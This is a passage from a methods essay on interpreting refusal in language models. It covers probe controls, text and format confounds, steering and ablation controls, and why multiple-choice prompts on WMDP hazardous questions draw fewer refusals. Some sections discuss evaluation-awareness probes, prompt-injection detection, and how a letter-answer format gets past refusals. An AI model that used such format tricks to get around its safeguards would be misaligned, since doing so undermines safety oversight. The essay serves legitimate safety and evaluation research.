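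Shuffling all the labels breaks every link between prompts and labels, including links that have nothing to do with refusal. Control tasks keep some of this structure. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced them for probes that identify parts of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the two steps: give each word in the vocabulary a random label, then use that label wherever the word appears. A probe can learn this task only by memorising words. The difference in accuracy is the probe's selectivity:

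$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe used relevant or spurious information. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

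For prompt structure, the control has to preserve the link between format and refusal. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a similar problem, because its outcome depended on a hidden state's position in the model's reasoning. To preserve this link, the researchers shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had detected more than position.

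An analyst can shuffle labels within each format in the same way. Suppose a model refuses 80% of plain questions and 20% of multiple-choice ones, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only the format can reach 80% accuracy by predicting refusal for every plain question and an answer for every multiple-choice one. Now suppose the real probe reaches 85%:

| Control | Expected accuracy of the control | Real probe's advantage |
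|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled across all prompts | About 50% | 35 points |
| Labels shuffled within each format | About 80% | 5 points |

Only 5 of the 35 points can't come from the format alone.

Another control in the source paper gives every hidden state at a position the same random label. This would be less useful with two formats, because the format is easy to detect from the hidden states and the control probe would be almost perfectly accurate. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the underlying issue that control tasks assume hidden states don't encode the random labels, so any success must come from the probe's capacity to learn. When that assumption fails, high accuracy on a control task doesn't mean that the probe is too flexible.

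### Probes that read the words

A probe can also succeed just by detecting words in the prompt. To control for this, researchers can train a second classifier on the text alone and attribute only the probe's improvement over that classifier to the hidden states.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* used a baseline that weights each word by how often it appears in the question and how rare it is overall. The hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B beat this baseline by 7.4 percentage points at predicting refusal. At predicting whether an answer would be correct, they beat the strongest text baseline by about 3 points or less, a gain within the variation between test runs, and in one subset they were 2.5 points worse. The probe's accuracy alone would not have shown this difference between predicting refusal and predicting correctness.

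The result varies by model. For refusal, the margin was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, where it could be noise. For correctness on two other datasets, Llama's hidden states added 21 to 25 points. The data split did not keep similar questions from the same source file together, so near-duplicates may have helped both the probe and the text baseline. All of these refusals concerned missing knowledge, so the margins may differ for safety refusals.

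*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined probes for harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets used in training, but simple word-count classifiers reached 84% to 100%. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that a request to make a bomb, for example, became a request to make bread. The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless, but 83% to 100% after GPT-4o also rephrased them. The probes had evidently learned to treat a certain way of phrasing instructions as a sign of harm.

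Alarming words also caused the probes to flag 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include a question about killing a Python process. An analyst using such a probe on the running example could conclude that the model represents the question as harmful, when the probe is only detecting "kill" or the phrase "How do I".

These failures don't show that the models lack a representation of harm. Wang and colleagues took their harmless training prompts from general collections of instructions and questions, so the probes could learn to separate them from the harmful ones by phrasing and vocabulary alone.

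A better-matched dataset gave a more favourable result. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. He tested each probe on safe and unsafe versions of a prompt type excluded from its training data, such as questions with ambiguous verbs. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC.

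On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so their scores seem to combine actual harmfulness with the appearance of harm. Tsatsos labelled requests as safe or unsafe and did not measure refusals, so a refusal probe still needs its own text baseline.

### Probes that read the format

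Format is an even more serious confound here, because it is the feature under study. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, demonstrated the problem with probes that are meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Such probes usually learn from benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts, which differ in format as well as purpose. She separated the two with a 2×2 design in Llama-3.1-8B. A language model rewrote user prompts as benchmark questions, and the opening turns of test dialogues served as conversational test prompts. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt as a test:

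| Prompts | Probe trained on benchmark questions and user prompts | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's labels followed the prompt format almost completely. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training groups. Tone can't explain it either, because almost all user prompts rewritten in an academic style without a benchmark format were still classified as user prompts. The rewriting itself needed checking, because some rewritten prompts initially contained answers. Removing these raised the share labelled as tests from between 55% and 70% to about 94%.

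The evidence that training on all four groups solves the problem is weaker. Devbunova tested the second probe on new prompts from the same four groups, and all the conversational test prompts came from one dataset, so the probe may simply have learned to recognise that dataset. It also labelled none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although researchers built both collections to test models.

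To rule this out, an analyst has to test the probe on a structure absent from training. For example, an analyst could train a refusal probe on plain questions and multiple-choice prompts, then test it on requests for JSON. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a direction that had an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark but did worse than chance on WildChat, a collection of user conversations. Testing on new requests in a familiar format would not have revealed this failure.

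Matched harmless examples in the training data also help. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes that look for malicious instructions hidden in the text an AI agent reads. Position in the conversation and text length alone, without any hidden states, gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. The researchers then added two kinds of examples to the training data: conversations without the malicious instruction, and harmless text formatted like one. Across six models, false alarms fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on the clean conversations and from 92–98% to 3–16% on the harmless look-alikes. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. These figures are for applications that appeared in training; in new applications, false alarms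 stayed low, but detection varied by model and threshold.

Son and colleagues built the closest equivalent for refusals, a dataset of 213 groups of four prompts. The prompts in each group share a topic and have similar wording. One asks about something fictional, so the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Another asks about a sensitive target, which leads to a safety refusal. The other two are controls that replace the fictional or sensitive target with an ordinary one, so that the model answers.

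Son and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of refusal have similar hidden states only because the prompts share a template. In Llama 3, the average cosine similarity was 0.898 for the refused prompts and 0.938 for the controls. The other five models showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that shared templates can't explain the similarity of the refused prompts, but this comparison doesn't rule that explanation out. If shared templates were the cause, the controls would be at least as similar as the refused prompts, and they were.

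They then subtracted each control's hidden state from that of its refused counterpart, which removes whatever the template adds equally to both. The average differences for the two kinds of refusal still had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. This is more convincing evidence of a shared component beyond the template, at least for clear cases, since the researchers had kept only groups in which all six models refused and answered as intended.

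The same subtraction works for a change of format. The analyst can pair the process question with a control that the model always answers, such as "How do I restart a process that won't stop?", and put both in each format:

$$\big(h_{\text{kill, letter}} - h_{\text{restart, letter}}\big) - \big(h_{\text{kill, plain}} - h_{\text{restart, plain}}\big)$$

If the letter format shifts every hidden state by the same amount, this difference is zero. Any nonzero difference is specific to the question that the model sometimes refuses.

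### A direction that follows grammar

In May 2026, a researcher posted a study to an online forum arguing that the refusal direction reflects grammar rather than danger. The study used 20 groups of four sentences, with each group covering every combination of register (instruction or statement) and content (harmful or neutral). For example, one group had an instruction to write a tutorial about bombs, the same instruction about candles, and a sentence describing each object. The researcher projected all 80 sentences onto a refusal direction in nine models, from DistilGPT-2, with 82 million parameters, to Llama-3.1-8B.

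The study measured each factor's effect with partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $SS_{\text{effect}}$ is the variation in the projections that the factor accounts for, and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the variation that no factor explains. The value, averaged over the models, was 0.638 for register and 0.083 for content. Register therefore accounted for about 64% of the variation left after setting aside content and the interaction. The effect of register was statistically significant in all nine models, and the effect of content in five. The two values have different denominators, so they are not shares of one total.

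This is a clear warning about the direction in the study, but that direction differs from the standard one. The researcher computed it by comparing the wording of answers, using 15 pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", whereas Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless instructions. The forum study also averaged the hidden states of all tokens in a sentence instead of reading one near the end of the prompt. Averaging dilutes the effect of changing one content word in a ten-word instruction, but it dilutes a change of register less because that affects many of the words.

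The sentences are not perfectly matched either. Each pair of instructions differs in a single word or phrase, but some pairs of statements differ in several. For example, the statement about bombs calls them explosive devices made from chemicals, while the one about candles calls them wax objects made from materials. Changing an instruction into a statement also removes the request, so there may be nothing left to refuse. The study didn't measure whether the models refused.

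To address the possible objection that a better direction would track content, the researcher computed one from the 20 pairs of harmful and neutral instructions. Register still had a much larger effect than content, with a partial eta squared of 0.613 compared with 0.006. This seems surprising, because both sides of each pair were instructions. The reason may be that the study used principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the average before finding the direction of greatest variation. If applied that way to the differences between harmful and neutral sentences, it would remove their average difference, which is what the difference-of-means method uses.

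The study therefore shows that a direction labeled "refusal" can mostly track grammar. It is still unknown whether the standard direction does too. A direct test would be to compute that direction at the last post-instruction token and apply it to the same requests worded as questions and as commands.

### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Interventions can test whether a component is sufficient for refusal in a set of prompts, by adding it to see if the model refuses, and whether it is necessary, by removing it to see if the refusal stops. A backup component can hide necessity by taking over after the removal. When the claim concerns a change of format, the analyst should use the change that the format itself produces in the component. Adding that change to the plain prompt tests whether it is enough to lower refusal, and reversing it in the other format tests whether the drop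 depends on it. The two tests can give different results, as Goel and colleagues found with the clinicians' guidance.

**Random controls.** Any large change to a hidden state can alter the answer, so the analyst should also test random directions of the same length. In Gemma 2 2B, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* added a refusal direction to the state of the last prompt token on questions the model had answered wrongly. This turned 30% of the answers into refusals when the added direction was 0.31 times the length of the state, and 40% when it was 0.92 times. Two random directions did so in 3% to 20% of cases, so part of the refusal direction's larger effect could come simply from disturbing the state.

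A random direction is a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it will be almost at right angles to anything the model uses. A direction computed from prompts with shuffled labels is a better control because it points along differences that occur between real prompts. The same study tested a shuffled-label direction in Qwen3-1.7B, and at moderate strengths it had no more effect than the random directions.

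Random attention heads serve the same purpose in ablation. Son and colleagues found that ablating the ten heads that contributed most to a component specific to knowledge refusals reduced that component much more than ablating random heads did. Heads in different layers can have very different effects, so the random heads should ideally come from the same layers as the heads being tested and have outputs of similar size.

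An intervention can push a hidden state into a region that no real prompt reaches. In the original Gemma experiment, adding a vector at least six times as long as the state turned up to 87% of wrong answers into refusals. This was more than double the effect of a vector 0.92 times the state's length, but it is weak evidence of how the model normally decides. In Qwen, one random direction also removed some refusals once it was longer than the state. The analyst should measure how far the projection varies between real prompts and stay within that range.

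**Side effects.** An intervention on refusal should leave other behaviour largely unchanged. In the study, pushing Qwen towards refusal by 0.9 times the state's length left it able to answer only 57% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Pushing in the opposite direction left nearly all of those answers correct. Side effects can therefore depend on the sign of the intervention as well as its size.

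An analyst should also test whether a component's effect differs between prompts. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) points out that a component that promotes refusal equally for all prompts only shifts the baseline and doesn't respond to harm. To study the process question, the analyst should repeat the intervention on a question the model always answers and on a request it should refuse. If the effect is the same for all three prompts, the component can't explain why the model treats the process question differently.

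An intervention may change how a reply begins without making the model refuse. In the same experiment on wrong answers, 97% of Qwen's replies began with a typical refusal opening, but only 30% were refusals. The researcher then forced the model to start with such an opening without changing its hidden states, and again about a third of the replies were refusals. The direction seems to act mainly by changing the first word. This test is easy to run, and it keeps an analyst from mistaking an effect on the opening for an effect on the whole decision.

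**The subspace illusion.** Patching one direction in a hidden state can create an effect that neither prompt would produce, even though it looks more precise than patching the whole state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can work through a pathway that is normally dormant.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first records the format, and the rest of the model ignores it. The second triggers refusal, but it is zero in both prompts. The donor's state is (2, 0) and the recipient's is (0, 0). An analyst patches the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the two coordinates:

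$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{recipient}} + \big(v \cdot (h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{recipient}})\big)\,v = (0,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (1,1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, so the model refuses. Neither prompt had activated that coordinate. The patch did so only because $v$ combines it with a coordinate that differs between the formats, so the result wrongly suggests that the format caused the refusal through $v$.

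Copying the donor's whole state exposes the problem, because the state (2, 0) causes no refusal. It is therefore suspicious if patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the full state, but this doesn't prove an illusion, since other parts of the full state may counteract a real effect. If the analyst can separate the part of the direction that later layers use from the part they ignore, patching each alone is more informative. In this example, patching either coordinate alone would not change the answer.

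### Minimum evidence for each claim

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| A structural feature changes refusal | Matched prompts in several wordings, human checks of the refusal labels in each format, and a larger change than between two identical runs |
| A part of the prompt raises refusal | Deleting it and replacing it both lower refusal more than the same change to random parts of equal length, and the result holds across paraphrases |
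| An attribution method reflects the model | Its results change when the weights are random, in addition to the evidence in the row above |
| Hidden states contain information about refusal | On new requests, the probe beats a text-only classifier and a control with labels shuffled within each format |
| A probe detects refusal rather than format | It also works in a format that was absent from training, and gives low scores to harmless controls in every format |
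| A component can cause refusal | Adding it at a strength found in real prompts produces complete refusals, more often than random or shuffled-label controls of equal size |
| Refusal depends on a component | Removing it lowers refusal more than removing matched random components, while other behaviour stays largely intact |
| A format changes refusal through a component | Adding the format's own change to the plain prompt reproduces the effect, reversing it in the other format undoes the effect, and a patch of the full state is consistent with both |

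## Worked example: why multiple-choice questions are refused less often

Chat models tend to refuse less when a prompt restricts the form of the answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six models 414 survey questions about public issues, using four versions of the instructions. Five of the six refused most often under the loosest version, which asked them to select an option but didn't demand a single letter. The effect depends on the task. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found it most clearly when models rated how offensive a text was. On that task, Llama3-8B refused 54.64% of the prompts that left the answer open. The effect was weaker for politeness ratings and almost absent when models judged whether one sentence follows from another.

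These studies measured only outputs, so they can't show what happens inside the models. Epifantsev and colleagues looked for an explanation in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They conclude that a multiple-choice prompt makes the model settle on a letter quickly, and that this suppresses a slower process that would otherwise lead to refusal. Parts of this account are well supported, but the evidence for the suppression is weak.

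### The gap in behaviour

Of the 3,668 WMDP questions in the study, 1,987 concern cybersecurity, 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry. In the open-ended format, Llama refused in 10.1% of its sampled answers and Qwen in 1.3%. In the multiple-choice format, the models almost never refused. A refusal in that format meant that the most likely first token was not one of the four answer letters.

These two measures could produce a gap even if the format had no effect. Suppose a model refuses a question 40% of the time in both formats. Ten samples will contain about four refusals, but the most likely first token can still be a letter, in which case the multiple-choice measure will record none.

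This can't explain the whole gap, because multiple-choice refusals were close to zero even for questions that Llama had refused in at least six of ten open-ended answers. Almost all of Llama's refusals open with "I", so the most likely first token for most of these questions must have been "I" in the open-ended format, but it was an option letter in the multiple-choice format.

Llama also chose the correct option about as often for these questions as for those it never refused. The researchers found no significant correlation in either model between choosing correctly and the number of refusals. A model can therefore select the right answer to a question that it usually declines to answer in its own words. This conclusion follows from the outputs alone.

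A first token can still misrepresent a reply. A common way to score multiple-choice tests compares only the probabilities of the answer letters, so it records a choice even when the written reply is a refusal. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that Llama2-7B-Chat refused every question in one subject of MMLU, which this scoring would have hidden. Epifantsev and colleagues avoid the problem by considering every token in the vocabulary. But they read only the first token of each reply, so their data don't show whether the models would have added a refusal after the letter.

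### What the lenses show

The researchers used the tuned lens to follow the first-token prediction through the layers:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter becomes likely (multiple choice) | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |
| Refusal opening becomes likely (open-ended) | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |

In multiple-choice prompts, the probability of the correct letter rose at the same depth whether or not the model refused the open-ended version of the question, and the probability of the refusal opening stayed near zero in every layer.

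The finding about the letter agrees with independent work. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) changed the position of the correct option in harmless questions, then copied the last token's hidden state from one version of a question into the other. In Llama-3.1-8B and two other models, one to three middle layers determined which letter the model gave. Later layers mainly increased that letter's probability.

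The flat line for refusal is less informative, because the researchers trained a separate lens for each format. Belrose and colleagues' method trains a lens to match the model's final output, which is almost always a letter in the multiple-choice format. A lens trained only on multiple-choice prompts can match that output well without ever predicting "I", even if the hidden states contain as much information about refusal as in the open-ended format. This objection doesn't apply to the correct letter, because predicting which of the four letters is correct requires information from the hidden state. Applying each lens to both formats, or training one lens on ordinary text and using it for both, would make the refusal lines comparable.

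Averaging may also exaggerate the contrast between a fast choice and a gradual refusal. Each curve is a mean over many questions. If "I" suddenly becomes likely at different layers for different questions, such as layer 12 for one and layer 24 for another, the mean rises gradually even though the probability jumps for each question. Plotting the questions individually would show whether this is happening.

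The model may also choose an option before the last token. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (*When Models Decide and When They Bind*, 2026) trained probes on elementary science questions in Qwen3-8B and a smaller Llama model. In the middle layers, the probes could identify the winning option from the line break right after the last option. They could identify the letter reliably only at the answer cue and in later layers. When the researchers reassigned the letters but kept the options in order, the early signal still matched the option, while the late signal matched the new letter. So the jump that Epifantsev and colleagues observed may be the point where the model turns an existing choice into a letter, and may not be when it decides to answer. Their description of the jump as commitment to an answer letter is still accurate.

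### The refusal direction in the two formats

Epifantsev and colleagues compared the formats by measuring the cosine similarity between each hidden state and a refusal direction. For Llama, they used layer 11 and the fifth token from the end, which is the end-of-turn marker after the user's text in Llama's template. The lens results come from the last token, so the two sets of results are for different token positions.

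| Prompts | Cosine similarity in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| Harmless reference | About 0.03 |
| Often-refused questions, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| The same questions, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| Harmful reference | About 0.34 |

The cosine with the refusal direction is about a third as large for the multiple-choice states as for the open-ended ones. The paper's abstract describes the multiple-choice states as about three times further from the direction, but cosine doesn't measure distance. The angles are roughly 88° for multiple-choice and 83° for open-ended, so the states are nearly perpendicular to the direction in both formats. Even in the open-ended format, the questions are only about a quarter of the way from the harmless to the harmful reference, although Llama refuses them most of the time.

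Longer hidden states could also lower the cosine. If the refusal component were unchanged, the multiple-choice states would have to be about three times as long to account for the drop. That would be surprising for the same token at the same layer, but the paper reports neither lengths nor projections.

The comparison also lacks harmless multiple-choice questions. Devbunova found that probes in this model could detect benchmark format at every layer she tested, from layer 8 on, so the format may well shift all hidden states relative to the refusal direction. If harmless multiple-choice questions had a cosine of −0.05, the hazardous ones would be about 0.09 above them, the same margin as in the open-ended format, and there would be no sign of suppression.

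A comparison within each format is more convincing. The cosine was higher for questions that Llama refused more often among the open-ended prompts, but about the same for all groups among the multiple-choice prompts. Longer states would shrink the differences between groups without removing them, and a uniform shift would leave them unchanged. This suggests that the signal separating often-refused from never-refused questions is weaker in the multiple-choice format, at least at this token and layer.

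In Qwen, all the cosines at layer 16 were close to zero. The researchers had only 40 refused questions with a correct multiple-choice answer and 27 with a wrong one, and they treat this result as suggestive.

They cite Devbunova's work as a reason to combine several methods, since any one of them might respond to format. But agreement between methods only helps if they have different weaknesses. The lens and the cosine both compare the same two prompts, which differ in their system prompt, options, length and sometimes wording, so any of these differences could affect both results.

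### The instruction, not the options

In the follow-up experiment described earlier, the probability of "I" was still about 0.5 when the prompt included only the options and an answer cue, so options alone don't prevent refusal. That probability fell to about 0.05 only when the prompt included the letter instruction, in either turn, and the probability of the correct letter then rose to about 0.75.

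This experiment used 154 questions that Llama had answered correctly as multiple choice, which favours a low refusal probability in that format. However, the researchers got the same result for questions it had answered wrongly. Qwen also gave a letter only after they added the instruction, although they had just 40 suitable questions for it.

It is unclear why the instruction works, because a model that follows it will make "I" less likely whether or not it still tends to refuse.

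### Does choosing a letter suppress refusal?

To test whether the choice of a letter causes the loss of refusals, Epifantsev and colleagues ablated attention heads. They projected each head's output into the vocabulary, added up its contributions to the logits of A, B, C and D, and ranked the heads by their average over correctly answered questions. They then ablated the top ten of Llama's 1,024 heads on other questions that it answered correctly as multiple choice but mostly refused in the open-ended format:

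| | Before ablation | Ten top heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct letter | About 0.77 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Probability of "I" | 0.007–0.008 | About 0.05 |

Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros or with averages from open-ended prompts gave similar results. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the results.

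The result supports some form of competition between letters and refusal openings, but the effect is small. If 0.5 is the level without the letter instruction, the ablation restored about 9% of the lost probability, and a letter remained by far the most likely answer. The researchers didn't check whether replies opening with "I" after the ablation were refusals. They had validated "I" as a proxy for refusal only on open-ended answers, and with four options in the prompt, a reply opening with "I" could also be "I think the answer is B".

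Competition can also arise in the last step of the computation, without any suppression of refusal. The softmax function makes all probabilities sum to 1, so lowering the logits of the letters raises the probability of every other token. The odds of "I" relative to the correct letter rose about eightfold:

$$\ln \frac{0.05/0.645}{0.0075/0.77} \approx 2.1$$

The ablation could produce exactly the reported probabilities by lowering all four letter logits by 2.1 and leaving the logit of "I" unchanged, provided that all tokens other than the four answer letters started with a combined probability of about 3%. The selected heads add the most to the letter logits, so we would expect removing them to lower those logits. Random heads add little to these logits, so removing them would not have the same effect, and the control can't rule out this explanation.

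Reporting logits would help because, as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, they can reveal components that lower a particular token's score, which probabilities may hide. If ablating the heads raises the logit of "I" relative to the logits of unrelated tokens, the heads had been lowering it. If ablation only lowers the letter logits, the heads had only been promoting the letters.

Another problem is that the heads are in layers 24 to 31, while the letter becomes likely earlier, in layers 15 to 18. They seem to correspond to the later heads in Wiegreffe and colleagues' account, which strengthen a letter that the model has already selected. Ablating them doesn't test whether selecting the letter prevents refusal.

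Neither letter selection in layers 15 to 18 nor the heads in layers 24 to 31 can cause the low cosine at layer 11, because the hidden state there depends only on computation in earlier layers. The cause must come earlier. For example, the letter instruction could weaken the refusal signal in early layers and separately start the selection of a letter, without the selection suppressing anything.

Finally, the ablation did not work in Qwen, where the letter stayed likely and the probability of "I" stayed near zero. Other heads may have compensated, or Qwen may have had little tendency to refuse in the first place. The researchers report that the ablation also failed under the system prompt that demands a letter. This failure weakens the causal claim more, because in their follow-up they identify that demand as the cause of the effect. They limit the claim to Llama, but they should also limit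 it to prompts without this instruction.

### Suppressed, or impossible to express?

Two explanations remain. The instruction to answer with a letter may stop the model from forming a tendency to refuse, or it may leave that tendency intact but make a letter the only acceptable first token. The experiments below would help distinguish these explanations, and each needs harmless multiple-choice questions as a control.

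| Experiment | Result if refusal is suppressed | Result if it can't be expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Offer an option for declining | The model rarely chooses it | The model chooses it for most questions it refuses in the open-ended format |
| Ask for a letter and then a sentence of explanation | The sentence supports the chosen option | The sentence often declines or takes back the answer |
| Compare the logit of "I" with that of "The", a common opening of ordinary answers | The difference falls to the level of harmless questions | The difference stays above that level |
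| Measure the projection on the refusal direction | Hazardous questions are no higher than harmless ones | Hazardous questions remain higher |
| Offer an option for declining, and copy the refusal component from a run without the letter instruction | The model declines more often | Little changes, because the component was already there |

Suppose the logit of "I" without the instruction is 2 above that of "The" for an often-refused question and 3 below it for a harmless one. If the instruction lowers both logits by 8, the differences stay at 2 and −3, and they still carry the information about refusal. If the difference for the often-refused question falls to −3, the same as for the harmless one, the instruction has removed that information. An analyst can run this test on existing prompts with hardly any extra computation.

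The last experiment in the table is the only one that intervenes on the proposed cause. The copied states should come from before layer 15, so that they precede the selection of the letter. The reverse intervention, removing the refusal component from the run without the letter instruction, would show whether that removal is enough to stop the refusals. Epifantsev and colleagues found that removing the direction lowers the probability of "I" for open-ended questions and leaves the letters almost unchanged for multiple-choice ones, but this result fits both explanations.

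Existing evidence suggests that the reason varies by model. In *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), most of the larger models usually chose an explicit refusal option when they had one, whereas Llama-3.1-8B chose it in 2.0% of cases and refused in its own words in another 33.3%. The larger models thus still seem inclined to refuse, but the usual format has no option for refusing. For Llama, the missing option explains at most part of the effect.

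Models also prefer to answer with a letter when safety is not at issue. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) tested models on questions that had no valid option. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B still picked an option in 40.3% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 46.5%. Telling the models that there might be no valid option made this less common, but every model still did it sometimes. A multiple-choice prompt may therefore discourage any reply other than a letter, including a refusal.

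### What multiple-choice safety scores can show

Accuracy on WMDP measures how well a model can pick out a correct answer about a hazardous subject, not whether it would give that answer to someone who asked directly. Two models with the same accuracy could refuse the open-ended questions at very different rates. The lack of refusals in the multiple-choice format doesn't show whether a model would answer a direct request either, since neither model refused in that format but Llama often refused elsewhere.

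Even as a measure of knowledge, the score is imperfect. Epifantsev and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models can answer some multiple-choice questions from cues in the options, without seeing the question. Other questions can't be answered without their options. For this reason, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a language model to sort WMDP's biology questions into those that need the options and those that would also work without them. Comparing formats on only the second group would make the open-ended versions closer matches to the multiple-choice originals.

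Multiple-choice scores can err in either direction. Gringras reports that a model scoring 90% on a test of social bias can score 99% on the same questions without the options. He attributes such gaps to the measurement, not to a change in the model's underlying safety. Subtracting a fixed amount from multiple-choice scores would therefore be the wrong way to correct them.

If a product makes a model sort messages into fixed categories, a multiple-choice test is more relevant than an open question. But the test has to use the prompts that the model will receive in practice, and software can change these without the evaluator noticing. When Gringras examined the map-reduce procedure, 75 of 150 prompts contained lettered options before the software split them into sub-questions. Afterwards, at most five of the sub-questions at any given position still had lettered options, so the models were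 mostly answering open-ended questions in what looked like a multiple-choice test.

Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results next to multiple-choice scores. They also suggest that the difference in cosine similarity between the formats could serve as a summary measure, though they don't yet propose it as a standard. A difference in refusal rates would be easier to interpret, as long as both formats allow the model to decline and researchers use the same definition of refusal for both. It could also be calculated for models whose hidden states are not available.

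## What can be learned without access to the model's internals

Most people who want to explain a refusal by a production model have output-only access, meaning that the interface returns text and sometimes token probabilities, but not hidden states or gradients. They can still measure which features of a prompt change the model's refusals and by how much, but they can't observe the computation that connects those features to the refusals.

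### Experiments that need only text

An analyst who controls the prompt can run a randomised experiment. For the process question, the analyst puts each of a set of harmless requests into both formats and sends all the prompts in random order, each in a new conversation. The random order helps keep changes in the service from being mistaken for effects of the format. Suppose the analyst sends all the plain questions on Monday and all the letter versions on Friday, and an update on Wednesday lowers the refusal rate by 10 percentage points in every format. The drop would look like an effect of the letter instruction. With the prompts in random order, the update would affect both formats about equally.

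Removing or replacing one segment at a time also requires only text, but it can miss interactions between segments. Sampled Shapley values take these into account without testing every combination. The analyst adds the segments to the baseline prompt one at a time in a random order and records how much each one changes the refusal score. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), a paper on an open-source library of attribution methods, notes that averaging a segment's changes over sampled orders gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. An estimate from only a few orders can still be far off by chance.

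*TokenSHAP* (2024) samples combinations of the prompt's tokens, generates a response to each combination, and measures the cosine similarity between that response and the response to the full prompt. Similarity is the wrong score for refusal because "I can help you kill that process" and "I can't help you kill that process" are almost the same text, while two refusals may have few words in common. The sampling procedure works just as well if a human or a model judge labels whether each response is a refusal.

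When a prompt is split into many small parts, it helps to report results by group. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) studies language models that stand in for people in choice experiments. It divides a prompt about flights into 49 components and groups their Shapley values into categories such as the question, the option labels, the answer instruction and the line breaks. A group's "mass" is the sum of its components' absolute Shapley values. As a baseline, the four components that describe the flights' attributes would hold 8.2% of the mass (4 of 49) if every component received equal credit.

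When the score is a refusal rate estimated from samples, adding up absolute values hides whether a group raises or lowers refusal and accumulates noise. Suppose a prompt has 20 labels and line breaks that have no effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The average absolute value is then about 1.6 points, which gives the group a mass of about 32 points. A safety reminder that raises refusal by 25 points would look less important. Adding up the signed values avoids this because the errors tend to cancel.

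### The number of calls

Each sampled answer only records whether the model refused on that occasion, so estimating a refusal rate takes many answers. Suppose the rate is $p_1$ in one condition and $p_2$ in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the analyst needs about this many independent answers per condition:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

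Detecting a change from 40% to 50% requires $7.85 \times 0.49 / 0.01 \approx 385$ requests per format. Detecting a change from 40% to 45% requires about 1,530, or about four times as many. Using the same requests in both formats usually reduces the number needed.

If a prompt has 12 segments, testing the effect of removing each one requires 13 conditions, including the full prompt, and about 5,000 calls. Sampling the full prompt more often is more efficient because every comparison uses it. With 850 answers for the full prompt and 245 for each of the others, about 3,800 calls give the same power. However, 12 tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time if they were independent. Dividing the significance level by 12 corrects for this, but raises the requirement to about 674 answers per condition, or roughly 8,800 calls with equal samples.

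Exact Shapley values for 12 segments need all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations. Collecting one answer for each would take fewer calls than removing the segments one at a time, but the estimates would be imprecise. The Shapley formula gives a lot of weight to the prompt with no segments, the full prompt and the 24 prompts that are one segment away from either, and a single answer is a very noisy estimate of the refusal rate for any of these. If the refusal rate is near 50% throughout, the standard error of each Shapley value is about 9 points. Collecting 50 answers for each of those 26 prompts reduces it to about 3 points and brings the total to about 5,400 calls.

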